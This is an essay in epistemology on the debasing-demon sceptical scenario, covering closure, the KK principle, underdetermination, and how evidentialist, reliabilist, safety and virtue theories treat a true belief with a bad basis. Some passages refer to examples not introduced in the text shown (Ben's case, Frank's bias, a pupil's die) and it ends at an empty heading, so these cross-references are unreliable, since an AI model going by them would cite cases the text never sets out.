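Many sceptical arguments rely on *closure*, the principle that if a person knows one thing, and knows that it implies another, then she knows the other too. (A more cautious version holds only that she is in a position to know it, since she may not have put the two together.) If Anna knows that her train leaves at nine, and that nine is before noon, she can know that it leaves before noon. The usual sceptical scenario is a brain in a vat, which has no body and gets all its experiences from a computer. Murphy (2013), in *The Defect in Effective Skeptical Scenarios*, sets out an argument that comes to this:

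1. If Anna knows that she has hands, and knows that having hands implies not being a brain in a vat, then she knows that she is not a brain in a vat.
2. She knows that having hands implies not being a brain in a vat.
3. She does not know that she is not a brain in a vat.
4. Therefore, she does not know that she has hands.

If we replace the vat with the debasing demon, the second premise becomes false. A person can have hands and still have debased beliefs, as Ben's case shows. Murphy makes the same point with a brain in a vat whose deceiver has programmed a week of its experiences in advance. The brain believes that someone is in the room, which happens to be true because a janitor is there emptying the bins.

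Anna can't *know* that she has hands if her belief is debased, so the sceptic can repair the argument by starting from what she knows about her own knowledge. If she knows that she knows she has hands, then by closure she can know that her belief is not debased. According to the sceptic, she can't know that, so she doesn't know that she knows she has hands. But she may still know that she has hands. Murphy finds this result much less worrying than ordinary scepticism, because most of what people think they know isn't about their own knowledge.

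### Must Anna be able to know that she knows?

Anthony Brueckner, replying to Schaffer in 2011, identified a premise that would turn doubt about Anna's knowledge of her own knowledge into doubt about her hands. Cunningham reports his reconstruction, which applied to Anna is as follows:

1. If Anna knows that she has hands, then she is in a position to know that she knows it.
2. If she knows that she has hands, then her belief is properly based.
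3. So, by closure, if she knows that she has hands, she is in a position to know that her belief is properly based.
4. She is not in a position to know that her belief is properly based, because she cannot rule out the debasing demon.
5. Therefore, she does not know that she has hands.

Philosophers call the first premise the *KK principle*, where "K" stands for "knows". Brueckner rejects it, and Murphy says the consensus is that it is false. A common objection is that it makes knowledge too intellectual. A two-year-old can know that her mother is in the kitchen without having the concept of knowledge. A defender could reply that the principle applies only to people who have that concept and time to reflect, but Timothy Williamson's 2000 argument against the principle applies to them too.

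Suppose a woman is looking at a distant tree that is 600 centimetres tall. She knows that it is not zero centimetres tall, and that she cannot tell its height to the centimetre by looking. So for any number *n*, she knows that if the tree is *n* + 1 centimetres tall, then she does not know that it is not *n* centimetres tall. Suppose that for some *n* she knows that the tree is not *n* centimetres tall. By KK, she can know that she knows this. She can then deduce that the tree is not *n* + 1 centimetres tall, and by closure she can know that too. If she starts from zero and repeats this step 600 times, she comes to know that the tree is not 600 centimetres tall. This is impossible, because the tree is 600 centimetres tall and nobody can know a falsehood.

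Williamson blames KK. Someone could blame closure instead, but this would not help the sceptic, because Brueckner's argument uses both principles. Someone who wants to keep both must say that for some values of *n* the woman does not know how imprecise her eyesight is, which is possible but seems unmotivated. A sceptic could also save the principles by denying that she knew anything about the tree, but this assumes part of what the sceptic set out to prove.

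KK also has defenders. According to Tana, Schaffer recognised in a footnote that his argument could rely on something like KK, which he thought might not be so implausible. Tana counts Tim Kraft and Beebe among those who followed him. Kraft argues that KK is no less plausible than closure. Beebe's *A Priori Skepticism and the KK Thesis* (2015) answers Hamid Vahid's objection that scepticism about a priori knowledge seems to depend on KK.

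One reason to accept KK is that its denial sounds strange in the first person. If a witness testified that the butler was in the pantry, and then added that she had no idea whether she knew this, the jury would wonder why she had said it. Another explanation of the oddity is that she invites the jury to rely on her and then withdraws the invitation, which is a fault in her testimony whether or not she knows where the butler was. Kraft's comparison of KK with closure does not settle the matter either, since two principles can be equally plausible without both being true.

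Murphy adds that a sceptic who gives up closure is still committed to KK. Suppose the sceptic insists that Anna must rule out every situation in which she would not know that she has hands. Then she must know that she is not in such a situation, which amounts to knowing that she knows.

### Must the sceptic attack justification?

Ballantyne and Evans (2013), in *Schaffer's Demon*, argue that any sceptic who uses the debasing demon must attack the claim that our beliefs are justified, and that this requires denying a plausible thesis about justification. Tana quotes the thesis, which they call *Transparency*. It concerns two questions a person can ask herself, whether something is true and whether she is justified in believing it, and holds that her answer to the former always determines her answer to the latter. Their argument, as Tana reports it, is roughly this:

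1. Anna's answer to whether she has hands always determines her answer to whether she is justified in believing that she has them.
2. Discovering whether she is debased would not change her answer to whether she has hands, because a debased belief can be true.
3. So discovering whether she is debased would not change her answer to whether she is justified.
4. Therefore, debasement makes no difference to whether she is justified in believing that she has hands.

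Tana first worries that this seems to let a belief's truth alone settle whether it is justified. On a more charitable reading, Ballantyne and Evans mean only that once Anna has *found out* that she has hands, she is justified in believing it. Tana accepts this but considers it trivial, because if Anna has found out that she has hands, she has already avoided debasement. The sceptic is asking whether she could find it out in the first place.

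The second premise is also doubtful. If Anna learns that her belief about the train came from a guess, she should stop treating the departure time as settled and check the timetable. The train may still leave at nine, but she has acquired an undercutting defeater, which changes how she should answer the question about the train. Her belief that she has hands is different because she can look at them again straight away and get the same answer. Her answer stays the same because she still has good evidence in view, not because the origin of a belief never matters.

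Transparency is more plausible as a description of how people deliberate than as a guide to what justifies their beliefs. A gambler who is certain that his horse will win will usually also think he has good reason to be certain. His view of the horse's chances may well determine his view of his own reasons, and both may be wrong. So even if someone's view of her own justification always followed her view of the facts, debasement could still deprive her of justification without her noticing.

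Cunningham objects that the sceptic need not claim that Anna lacks propositional justification for believing she has hands, since knowledge also requires her to believe it *for* her good reasons. His own version of the sceptical argument does deny that she has justification for believing she is not debased. As he notes, Ballantyne and Evans do not apply their argument to that belief. It is hard to see how they could, because finding out whether she is debased would change Anna's answer to that very question.

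### Evidence against the demon

Conee grants that the demon is possible but thinks we can still know that our apparent knowledge is genuine. We can accept that something is possible and still have good evidence that it hasn't happened, as when someone accepts that her bank could make a mistake but has checked her balance against her receipts.

Cunningham quotes two kinds of evidence from Conee. First, memory and perception show that people's beliefs regularly go together with evidence for them. For example, people believe that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* when they have memories that support this, and that they are sitting down when they have the experiences of someone sitting down. Conee thinks the best explanation of this pattern is that the evidence produces the beliefs. Second, when people draw a conclusion, they often have a marked impression that they are relying on the evidence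 for it.

Cunningham's sceptic replies that, because the demon imitates the impression of relying on evidence, that impression is evidence of proper basing only for someone who has already ruled the demon out. He says the appeal to a pattern is circular in a similar way. To know that her beliefs go together with her evidence, Anna must know that she has come to hold those beliefs. The sceptic argues that she can learn this from an apparent inference only if she already has warrant for thinking the inference is genuine.

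The charge is less convincing against the pattern. People can know what they believe without knowing why they believe it. Ben knows that he believes he has hands, and is wrong only about the source of that belief. So Anna can notice that she believes it is raining when she hears rain on the roof, and stops believing it when she sees a dry street, without assuming anything about what causes these changes.

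However, a careful demon could produce the same pattern by always giving Anna a guess that fits her evidence. Conee then needs to say that the ordinary explanation is better than the demonic one. The ordinary one is simpler, since it doesn't need a hidden agent who studies her evidence and selects matching guesses. Cunningham considers a proposal of this sort, in which Anna also relies on her memories of past apparent inferences, but replies that such appeals to the best explanation face well-known problems. An obvious one is that a sceptic will ask why the simpler explanation should be more likely to be true.

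Tana finds it puzzling that Conee accepts the demon as a genuine possibility but treats debasement as at most a "localized causal oddity". To know that debasement is only local, one would need a justified belief about which of one's evidence had escaped it, and Conee does not explain how that belief itself escapes debasement. Conee can reply that his evidence supports the conclusion that debasement is only local, whether or not anyone believes it on a proper basis. But this gives Anna only propositional justification for thinking that she is not debased. To know it, she must also believe it for the reasons Conee describes.

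Whether this is a vicious circle depends on what one may take for granted when answering a sceptic. Leite (2009), in *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, doubts that sceptical arguments arise from ordinary practice, and disputes the view that using ordinary evidence against a demon begs the question. Everyday cases offer him some support. If a stranger suggests, without giving a reason, that a hypnotist might have created Anna's memory of breakfast, she can reasonably answer that she remembers making the toast. But that answer is no longer good enough if he shows her a receipt from the hypnotist with her signature on it. A sceptic can still reply that ordinary practice is too lenient, but then needs an argument for the stricter standard.

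### Underdetermination and the act of inferring

Cunningham constructs a sceptical argument that relies on *underdetermination* rather than KK. Underdetermination is the principle that a person knows something only if her evidence decisively favours it over every scenario in which it is false. A witness who saw one of two identical twins leave a shop does not know which twin it was if what she saw fits both equally well.

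This principle does not directly threaten Anna's knowledge that she has hands. As Murphy points out, her belief could still be true if it were debased, so the two are not rivals and her evidence need not favour one over the other. Debasement is instead a rival to the hypothesis that she has what it takes to know that she has hands. A sceptic who sets these two hypotheses against each other again shows at most that she does not know that she knows. Cunningham avoids this problem by starting with a claim that is incompatible with debasement, namely that Anna has just inferred one thing from another. Suppose she sees a wet street and infers that it has rained.

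1. If a demon were debasing Anna, she would only *seem* to infer that it has rained.
2. Her only evidence about whether she inferred it is how things seem to her, and this would be the same if a demon were debasing her.
3. She can know that she inferred it only if she is already in a position to know that no demon is debasing her.
4. By underdetermination, how things seem to her cannot tell her that no demon is debasing her.
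5. Therefore, she cannot know that she inferred it.

The first premise uses Cunningham's distinction between genuine and merely apparent inferences. The third is his *Priority* principle. Without it, Anna could argue that she has just drawn an inference, and that nobody draws one while a demon is debasing their beliefs, so there is no demon. All three of his principles have counterparts in the traditional argument that perception cannot give us knowledge, and he thinks a philosopher who finds those counterparts plausible should find his principles plausible too.

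So far the conclusion is only about what Anna knows of her own reasoning. Cunningham gets from there to a conclusion about knowledge in general by treating inference as a *basic action*, something a person does without doing it by means of anything else. Moving a finger against a switch is a basic action, but boiling the kettle is not, because one does it by pressing the switch. The rest of the argument is this:

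1. Drawing an inference is a basic action.
2. Nothing counts as a person's basic action unless it is possible for her to know that she is doing it, or has just done it.
3. Since nobody can know that she has drawn an inference, nobody draws any.
4. To believe something for a reason, a person must be able to infer it from that reason.
5. Therefore, nobody believes anything for a reason, and so nobody knows anything.

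Cunningham defends the first of these premises on the grounds that we hold people responsible for what they believe. Responsibility seems to require control, and people exercise that control by reasoning. For the second, he argues that it is hard to see how someone could control what she is doing if she could not possibly know that she was doing it. He stresses that this premise is weak, because it requires only that it be possible for Anna to know about each inference she draws, not that she actually know.

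Cunningham gives two reasons to think the argument applies to perception, even though people do not normally infer that they have hands from seeming to see them. Even if Anna's experience is her reason, she may justify her belief by citing a further belief *about* the experience, which would be an inference. Alternatively, moving directly from an experience to a judgement may itself be a mental action, in which case the sceptic can ask how Anna knows she has performed it.

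The weakest part of this argument is the claim that evidence about one's inferences can come only from how they seem. Suppose a future neurologist could trace the causes of Anna's beliefs, and told her that seeing the wet street had led her to conclude that it had rained. If a demon had based her belief on a guess instead, the neurologist would have found a different cause, so Anna's evidence would differ between the two cases. The premise about basic actions requires only that her knowledge be *possible*, so one possible case of this kind would block the argument.

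A sceptic could let the demon deceive the neurologist or invent her report. But that would bring back Descartes's deceiver, and the debasing demon was attractive because it could threaten knowledge without falsifying anything. The sceptic could instead require that people be able to know their own actions without help from others. This requirement is plausible for raising an arm, but it is much stronger than the one Cunningham defends. It is also less plausible for inference, since people often misjudge what led them to a conclusion.

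The argument also undermines itself, because if nobody has ever inferred anything, then nobody has inferred scepticism from Cunningham's premises. Wright used a similar difficulty against the sceptic. Tana answers a related objection by suggesting that sceptics only borrow their opponents' principles to show that those principles are self-defeating. That answer fits Cunningham's purpose well, because he is not a sceptic and accepts that his argument may be a reason to reject his own account of inference.

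### Tana's version

Tana also appeals to underdetermination, but thinks the usual formulation is too narrow for a debasing demon. It requires a person to have better support for her belief than for its competitors, so it is still about the danger of believing something false. He instead uses a principle of Duncan Pritchard's, which Pritchard regards as equivalent to the usual one. Under this principle, a person with a rationally grounded belief lacks a rational basis for believing the opposite. Tana takes it to mean that a belief without adequate support is arbitrary, and that an arbitrary belief is not knowledge even if it is true.

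It is hard to see how a sceptic could use Pritchard's principle in an argument from the debasing demon. To show that Anna's belief is not rationally grounded, the sceptic would have to show that she has a rational basis for thinking that she has *no* hands, and the possibility that she is guessing does not provide one. The idea that arbitrary beliefs are not knowledge is more promising, but nearly everyone already accepts it. Combined with the possibility that Anna's belief is arbitrary, it implies only that she might not know that she has hands, but the sceptic needs to show that she doesn't know.

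Tana thinks that to answer the sceptic we must vindicate our beliefs by showing that they rest on good reasons. He denies that this amounts to KK, because underdetermination requires only that beliefs respond to good reasons, not that the believer know that they do. But if responding to good reasons is enough, Anna meets the requirement as long as her belief responds to what she sees. If she must also show that it does, Tana's requirement is very close to KK.

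He also connects the demon with the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics, who argued that justifying a belief is always impossible, circular or arbitrary. This comparison explains why he thinks the problem would remain without a demon. The demon therefore seems to add little to his argument, because we can ask what makes any ground a good one without imagining that someone has tampered with it.

Tana claims that a relentless demon would destroy even propositional justification. His claim depends on the premise that a person's reasons must be ones she can base beliefs on. Otherwise, he argues, something beyond human reach could justify us merely by existing, which he considers absurd. According to Tana, Janvid disagrees and holds that the demon attacks only doxastic justification.

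Tana's argument is compatible with a moderate view, on which a person must be aware of something for it to be her reason but need not be able to base a belief on it at that moment. A woman who sees flames but is too frightened to believe that her house is on fire still has a reason to believe it. It would be strange to say that, because of her fear, she has no more reason to believe it than if she had never seen the flames. So Janvid seems to be right about what the demon must attack. Even if Tana were right, he would have shown only that the demon's victims lack reasons, which does not imply that there are any victims.

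### What it costs to resist the sceptic

Nearly everyone in this debate rejects the sceptic's conclusion. In *On Being Debased*, Raleigh (2025) presents what he calls a "new and improved way" of resisting debasing scepticism. He also explores how the scenario connects with controversial principles in epistemology and tries to clear up misunderstandings about it. Bondy and Carter do not accept that the demon is possible. An opponent of the sceptic who does accept this has to decide which principle to give up.

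Those who reject KK, as Brueckner and Murphy do, must accept that Anna may know she has hands without being able to establish that she knows it. Tana complains that this can make knowledge a gift of nature, which people have only when things happen to go well. But some dependence on luck seems unavoidable for anyone who cannot check all of their own cognitive faculties. Giving up closure would also stop Brueckner's argument, but the result would be harder to accept. Anna might know that she knows she has hands, see that this implies that her belief is properly based, and still be in no position to know that it is. Cunningham's argument would be unaffected, because it does not use closure.

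An opponent of Cunningham could reject Priority by following Pryor's view of perception, on which an experience can justify a belief without one's first having reason to dismiss sceptical scenarios. Similarly, an apparent inference might justify Anna in thinking that she has inferred something, unless she has a reason to doubt it. The problem is that she can then seemingly dismiss the demon just by noticing that she has drawn an inference, which is rather like testing a thermometer against its own reading. Conee avoids this problem by offering evidence against the demon, but he needs to defend using simplicity as a guide to truth. Someone who gives up underdetermination altogether has to explain why Anna has knowledge but the witness who saw a twin does not.

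One could also claim that a genuine inference gives Anna better evidence than a merely apparent one. The drawback is that people can then be wrong about what evidence they have, even after careful reflection. The earlier examples of people misjudging their own reasons make this easier to accept.

Tana suggests a more radical solution based on Leite's work, which treats justification as public. If a good reason is one that other people can recognise and defend as good, reasons have no hidden quality for a demon to remove. But Ben could give an excellent public defence of his belief that he has hands, and the belief would still have come from a guess. Making the quality of reasons public does not determine which reasons a person's belief is actually based on.

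The reply to Cunningham that gives up the least may be to deny that people must be able to know about their own inferences. Anna could then reason, and be responsible for reasoning well, even if she could never establish that a particular piece of reasoning had led her to her conclusion. This would weaken the connection between control and self-knowledge, but we may have to accept that anyway, because we already criticise people for prejudiced conclusions when they sincerely believe that they were following the evidence.

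## If a true belief really has a bad basis, is it still knowledge?

Suppose a demon really has debased one of Ben's beliefs. Ben is standing in a station with ten platforms, and the departure board in front of him correctly shows that his train leaves from platform four. He sees the board clearly and believes this, but what he sees plays no part in producing the belief. It only seems to him that he read it off the board.

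Schaffer described his demon as allowing people true beliefs only as guesses, and two very different demons fit that description. The *chance demon* makes Ben guess, and whether he is right is a matter of luck. If he guessed every morning, he would be right about one time in ten, and today is one of those times. The *truth-giving demon* looks up the platform each morning and plants the correct answer in Ben's mind, so he is always right. With either demon, Ben has the same experience and doesn't use the evidence in front of him.

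By definition, a debased belief has a basis unfit for knowledge, but the definition doesn't settle which bases are unfit. Almost everyone would include a blind guess that happens to be true. *Reliabilism and Its Rivals*, an introduction to theories of justification, lists "shoddy guesswork" with bias and wishful thinking among the obvious sources of unjustified belief. Philosophers disagree about a basis that has nothing to do with the believer's evidence but never produces a false belief.

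### Evidence and seemings

*Evidentialism* is the view that what a person is justified in believing depends on her evidence. In 1985 two of its best-known defenders, Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, called a belief *well-founded* when it fits the person's evidence and she holds it on the basis of evidence that it fits. Ben can see the board, so his belief that the train leaves from platform four fits his evidence. But the belief isn't well-founded, because he doesn't base it on what he sees. An evidentialist who thinks that knowledge requires well-founded belief will deny that Ben knows the platform, whichever demon is at work. The truth-giving demon's perfect record makes no difference, since Ben has no evidence about it.

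This verdict depends on the board not being Ben's basis. On the stronger doxastic theory, a reason becomes someone's basis as soon as she judges it to be good, so the board would be Ben's basis and his belief would be well-founded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on basing points out that this theory is hard to combine with the view that a belief's causes determine whether it is justified.

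Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a proper basis is not enough for knowledge, using examples of people who have good grounds for a belief but are right only by luck. *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) describes a man who looks at a sheep-shaped object in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. There is one, but it is hidden behind the object. His belief is properly based on what he sees, but he still doesn't know that there is a sheep in the field. Evidentialists need a further condition to deal with such luck, whereas Ben already fails the basing condition.

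Michael Huemer's *phenomenal conservatism* holds that if something seems true to a person, and she has no defeater, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it. It seems to Ben that the board says "four", so he has justification for believing that his train leaves from platform four. But he does not hold the belief on that basis, so this view agrees with evidentialism that his actual belief is not justified.

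It also seems to Ben that he got his belief about the platform by reading the board. This supports a second belief, that he read the platform off the board. If he holds that second belief because of how things seem to him, it is justified even though it is false. Ben can therefore be justified in thinking that his belief about the platform is justified when it is not. This is no more contradictory than a shopkeeper having good reason to think that her accounts are in order when they are not.

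A demon could also interfere earlier, by corrupting the seeming itself. Peter Markie imagines two prospectors looking at the same gold nugget. It seems to both of them to be gold, to one because he has learnt to recognise gold, and to the other only because he badly wants to find some. Huemer's phenomenal conservatism gives both of them some justification. Markie finds this implausible, and he seems right, because the second prospector's experience reflects his hopes more than the nugget. Similarly, if Ben's guess made it seem to him that the train leaves from platform four, and he believed it because of that seeming, phenomenal conservatism would count his belief as justified. It would not follow that he knew it, because defenders of the view can accept that a justified belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge.

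### Reliability

*Process reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman introduced in 1979, makes the believer's evidence much less important. In Ernest Sosa's generic version, from *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process of acquiring or keeping beliefs that produces a high enough proportion of true ones. The chance demon's process yields one true belief in ten, so Ben's belief is unjustified. The truth-giving demon's process yields only true beliefs, so Ben's belief is justified even though he didn't use the board.

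The *generality problem*, one of the three problems that Sosa raises for generic reliabilism, makes this verdict less secure than it looks. We can describe the process behind any belief in many ways, and how reliable it is can depend on the description. Under the truth-giving demon, Ben is accepting whatever comes into his head, which is usually a poor way to form beliefs, but he is also accepting answers from someone who has looked them up, which is an excellent way. Goldman counts only what happens inside the believer as part of the process, but the demon can still affect its reliability, because how often an internal process leads to truth depends on the world in which it operates. In this demon's world, accepting whatever comes into his head about platforms is a very reliable way for Ben to form beliefs.

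Goldman saw the difficulty in 1979 and described a benevolent demon who arranges things so that beliefs formed by wishful thinking usually come true. He considered three responses. The first was to accept that such beliefs are justified. The second was to measure reliability only in environments nobody manipulates, which would make Ben's belief unjustified. However, people learn a great deal in places others have arranged for that purpose, such as a classroom or a station with a departure board. The third was to say that we condemn wishful thinking because we believe it fails in the actual world, and that we carry this opinion over to imaginary worlds where it succeeds.

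David Armstrong had proposed a stricter theory in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reliabilism explains, he compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a reliable thermometer. On his theory, a belief that does not rest on inference is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth by the laws of nature. A demon may be dependable without being subject to any such law, so Armstrong could deny that Ben knows. But he couldn't give this answer if we replaced the demon with a machine that copied platform numbers from the station's computer into Ben's brain.

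### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers usually offer sensitivity and safety as conditions on knowledge rather than on justification, and both concern what would have happened if things had been different. Ben's belief is insensitive under the chance demon, because he would have guessed platform four even if the train had been leaving from platform seven. His belief is sensitive under the truth-giving demon, because in that case she would have planted the belief that it was leaving from platform seven.

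Failing the sensitivity test does not prove that someone lacks knowledge. Pritchard describes Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his building and a few minutes later believes it is in the basement. He has every reason to think the chute works, and he seems to know where the bag is. But he would have believed the same thing if the bag had got stuck on the third floor. Examples like this have led many philosophers to prefer safety to sensitivity. Ernie's belief is safe as long as the chute has no snag that could easily have caught the bag.

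Safety has trouble with beliefs that could not be false, such as the pupil's belief about the sum of two and three, reached by rolling a die. Pritchard's example is Mathema, who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator without knowing that it is broken and produces answers at random. It happens to display the correct answer, 156. Pritchard argues that we should ask what she could easily have come to believe *in the same way*, even if that belief had a different content. The calculator could easily have displayed 165, and she would have believed that instead, so her belief is unsafe. The same reply applies to the pupil and Ben. Even if Ben's train always leaves from platform four, the chance demon could easily have had him guess "seven".

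*Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* argues that this does not solve the problem, and a small change to the calculator example shows why one might think so. Suppose the calculator is jammed and always shows 156. Mathema's belief that 12 × 13 = 156 is safe if her method is to enter that particular sum, since she gets the right answer every time, but unsafe if her method is to trust the calculator with any sum. The generality problem therefore affects safety as well as reliabilism.

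Safety also differs from having a good chance of being right. In Pritchard's example, Lottie has a ticket in a lottery with very long odds. After the draw, she concludes from the odds alone that she has lost. She is right, but most people would say she doesn't know it until she sees the result, for instance in a newspaper. Yet the newspaper is more likely to contain a misprint than her ticket was to win. Pritchard's explanation is that very little would have had to be different for her ticket to win. A chance demon who made people guess that their lottery tickets had lost would therefore give them beliefs that were almost always true but still unsafe.

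Whether Ben's belief passes the safety test depends on how reliably the truth-giving demon helps him. If she nearly left him to guess for himself this morning, he could easily have been wrong. But if her habits are as settled as the workings of Ernie's chute, Ben's belief is safe in the same way as Ernie's.

### Norman and Truetemp

Well before Schaffer, critics of reliabilism had devised examples of people who are always right but have no idea why. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain matters. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he has no evidence about where the President is. BonJour concludes that the belief is irrational from Norman's own point of view, and that its reliability does not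 justify it.

In an example from Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly puts a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp accepts these thoughts without asking where they come from, and he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer holds that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is correct, so he doesn't know the temperature.

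Goldman later replied to BonJour that Norman ought to be suspicious. If Norman had such a power, he would expect some sign of it, such as a record of successful predictions. Since he has none, he has reason to think that his belief about the President comes from an unreliable source, and this undermines its justification. A reliabilist can therefore agree with BonJour about Norman, but the reply does not help with Ben, who has no reason to be suspicious. Ben thinks he read the platform on a board in plain view, which is a regular source of reliable information. So a reliabilist who uses Goldman's reply to deny that Norman is justified still has to accept that Ben is justified under the truth-giving demon, although Ben is the one with a false idea of where his belief came from.

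A reliabilist could instead hold that reliability is enough for some kinds of belief but not for others. Simple perceptual beliefs might need no supporting reasons, while beliefs about the President's whereabouts or the day's train platforms do. This would exclude both Norman and Ben, but it concedes that reliability alone does not justify their beliefs, which is all BonJour wanted to show.

People can also seem to know something without being able to explain how they know it. Philosophers often discuss people who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones but cannot say how they do it, and many think that these people know which chicks are male. They may think so partly because they imagine someone whose skill has been tested at work and who, unlike Norman, has a good record to rely on.

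### Temp and the believer's own ability

Pritchard's most important example for the truth-giving demon is Temp, who forms his beliefs about a room's temperature by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and fluctuates at random within a certain range, but a hidden helper controls the heating so that the room is at the temperature shown whenever Temp looks. Temp is always right and has no reason to suspect anything. Pritchard holds that he still doesn't know the temperature, because the helper, rather than his own abilities, makes his beliefs correct.

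Pritchard adds that Temp's beliefs have the wrong "direction of fit" with the facts. Normally a thermometer responds to the room's temperature, but Temp's helper changes the temperature to match the thermometer. Ben's case is different because the truth-giving demon finds out the platform first and then plants the answer, so his belief follows the facts. A demon who planted "four" and then moved the train to platform four would be more like Temp's helper. Since Ben's belief has the right direction of fit, if he lacks knowledge under the truth-giving demon, it must be because he owes his success to her.

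The difference also affects sensitivity. Pritchard thinks Temp's beliefs satisfy any plausible condition meant to exclude luck. This is convincing for safety, but less so for sensitivity. When we ask what would have happened if things had been different, we usually hold earlier events fixed, and Temp's thermometer shows 20 degrees before the helper adjusts the room. If the room had not been at 20 degrees, the most natural explanation is that the helper made a mistake, and Temp would still have believed it was 20. So sensitivity may exclude Temp's belief, but it does not exclude Ben's.

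*Virtue epistemology* tries to explain such cases by requiring that a person reach the truth through her own ability. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can hit the target by luck if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. For Sosa, knowledge is like a shot that hits the target *because* it is skilful. John Greco similarly argues that a person who knows something deserves credit for getting it right. Ben deserves no credit under either demon, because the chance demon made him guess and the truth-giving demon looked up the platform for him.

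For Pritchard, an ability must be reliable and must also work together with a person's other ways of forming beliefs. His example is Alvin, whose brain lesion causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. The belief cannot be false, but it comes from a malfunction, and Alvin does not know that he has a lesion. Truetemp is a harder case. If he learnt about his device and checked it against ordinary thermometers for a year, he could come to use it much as other people use a hearing aid, and it would be natural to say that he then knew the temperature. Ben cannot do this because he thinks he already knows where his beliefs come from. If the board wrongly showed platform seven, the demon would still plant "four", and Ben would think he had read it on the board.

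Philosophers disagree about how large a part ability must play in knowledge. On the strong version of virtue epistemology, ability must be the main explanation of why the person is right. This excludes Ben and Temp, but it also seems to exclude a tourist who learns where the station is by asking a stranger, because the stranger deserves most of the credit. The weak version requires only that the belief be true and come from the person's ability. Christoph Kelp has argued that this requirement is too weak because it wrongly counts Temp as knowing, since he uses his eyes to read the thermometer and reads it correctly. The weak version still excludes Ben, who does not do even that much.

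Milburn (2015) sorts these theories into pure anti-luck accounts, which define knowledge by safety alone, pure virtue accounts, which define it by ability alone, and mixed accounts, which require both. Pritchard defended a pure safety account in 2005 and later changed to a mixed one, as Carter explains in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*. The Temp case shows why he thinks safety is not enough. *A Defense of Anti-Luck Epistemology* argues instead that a condition against luck is enough. Someone who accepts that view and understands the condition as safety should say that Ben knows his platform under the truth-giving demon.

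In the table, the verdicts concern Ben's belief that his train leaves from platform four.

| Theory | Chance demon | Truth-giving demon |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentialism | Not well-founded, so not knowledge | Not well-founded, so not knowledge |
| Phenomenal conservatism | Unjustified, unless the guess works through a seeming | Unjustified, unless the planted answer works through a seeming |
| Process reliabilism | Unjustified | Justified, unless we measure reliability in ordinary conditions |
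| Sensitivity | Fails | Passes |
| Safety | Fails, if his other possible guesses count | Passes, if the demon is dependable |
| Virtue epistemology | Not knowledge | Not knowledge |
| Safety and ability together | Not knowledge | Not knowledge |

### The new evil demon problem

The Norman case suggests that a reliable process is not *enough* for justification. In 1983 Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used a demon to argue that it is not *necessary* either. Their argument is called the "new evil demon problem" because they used the demon against reliabilism, whereas Descartes had used his to raise doubts about knowledge.

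Suppose a Cartesian demon has deceived Dora all her life, though she reasons as well as any ordinary passenger. There is no station, but she seems to see a board showing platform four, reads it carefully, and believes that her train leaves from there. Simple reliabilism implies that her belief is unjustified, because her methods are unreliable in her world. Yet she seems to have done everything anyone could ask of her. Cohen observed in 1984 that if a demon were deceiving us, we would still have all the reasons we actually have for our beliefs.

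The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reliabilist replies. One is to deny that Dora is justified. Others measure the reliability of her methods in worlds other than her own. In 1986, Goldman proposed using *normal worlds*, meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Reading signs is reliable in normal worlds, so Dora is justified. But accepting whatever comes into one's head is unreliable there, so Ben loses the justification he had under the truth-giving demon. Reliabilists who adopt this reply therefore agree with the evidentialist about both Dora and Ben, but they still explain the verdicts by reliability.

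Ben may seem to deserve the same sympathy as Dora, because both are victims of demons and neither can detect the interference. In one respect Ben is better off. According to *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, our evidence includes publicly known facts about the world, which victims of radical deception lack, though they often have enough other evidence to be justified. Ben has the public evidence too, because he is looking at a real board that shows the right platform.

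But Dora seems justified because she responds sensibly to her evidence, whereas Ben does not respond to his at all. Cohen's observation shows that Ben has good reasons, but not that he believes for those reasons. So the new evil demon problem gives us no reason to think that Ben's belief is justified.

Some philosophers would resist this because they think that people whose situations are the same from the inside must be equally justified. Egeland (2018), in *The demon that makes us go mental*, defends *mentalism*, the view that justification depends only on mental states a person could be in whether or not the world is as she takes it to be. Mentalists can still treat Ben differently from an ordinary passenger. Her experience of the board leads to her belief, while Ben's does not, and a mentalist can count this connection between mental states as relevant to justification. Someone who thinks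 that justification depends only on what a person could discover by reflection cannot appeal to this connection, because Ben could not discover that he lacks it. She would have to say that he is as justified as the other passengers. She would also have to say that an employer whose prejudice determines whom he prefers is as justified as an unprejudiced one, as long as no amount of reflection would reveal the prejudice to him, and this counts heavily against her view.

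### Blameless but unjustified

A person can be blameless without having acted rightly. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle has an excellent excuse, but she still gave the wrong drug. Similarly, it's tempting to call Ben's belief justified largely because it would seem unfair to criticise him, but that unfairness would show only that he is blameless.

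Some reliabilists and other externalists use this distinction to answer the new evil demon problem, saying that Dora has an excuse for her beliefs but no justification. Madison argues against this reply in *On justifications and excuses*. Calling Dora merely excused does seem ungenerous, because she weighed her evidence properly and it supported what she believed.

The distinction fits Ben much better. He did not weigh his evidence, though he is blameless for thinking he did. In 1988 Goldman introduced *weak justification* for beliefs that come from an unreliable method when the believer does not think the method is unreliable and has no reliable way of finding out. Under the chance demon, Ben's belief meets this description. But weak justification is a kind of blamelessness, and Goldman contrasts it with the *strong* justification that comes from using a proper method. Frank, whose bias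 leads him to dismiss women's forecasts, may not even be blameless, because he could have discovered his bias.

### An improper basis without unreliability

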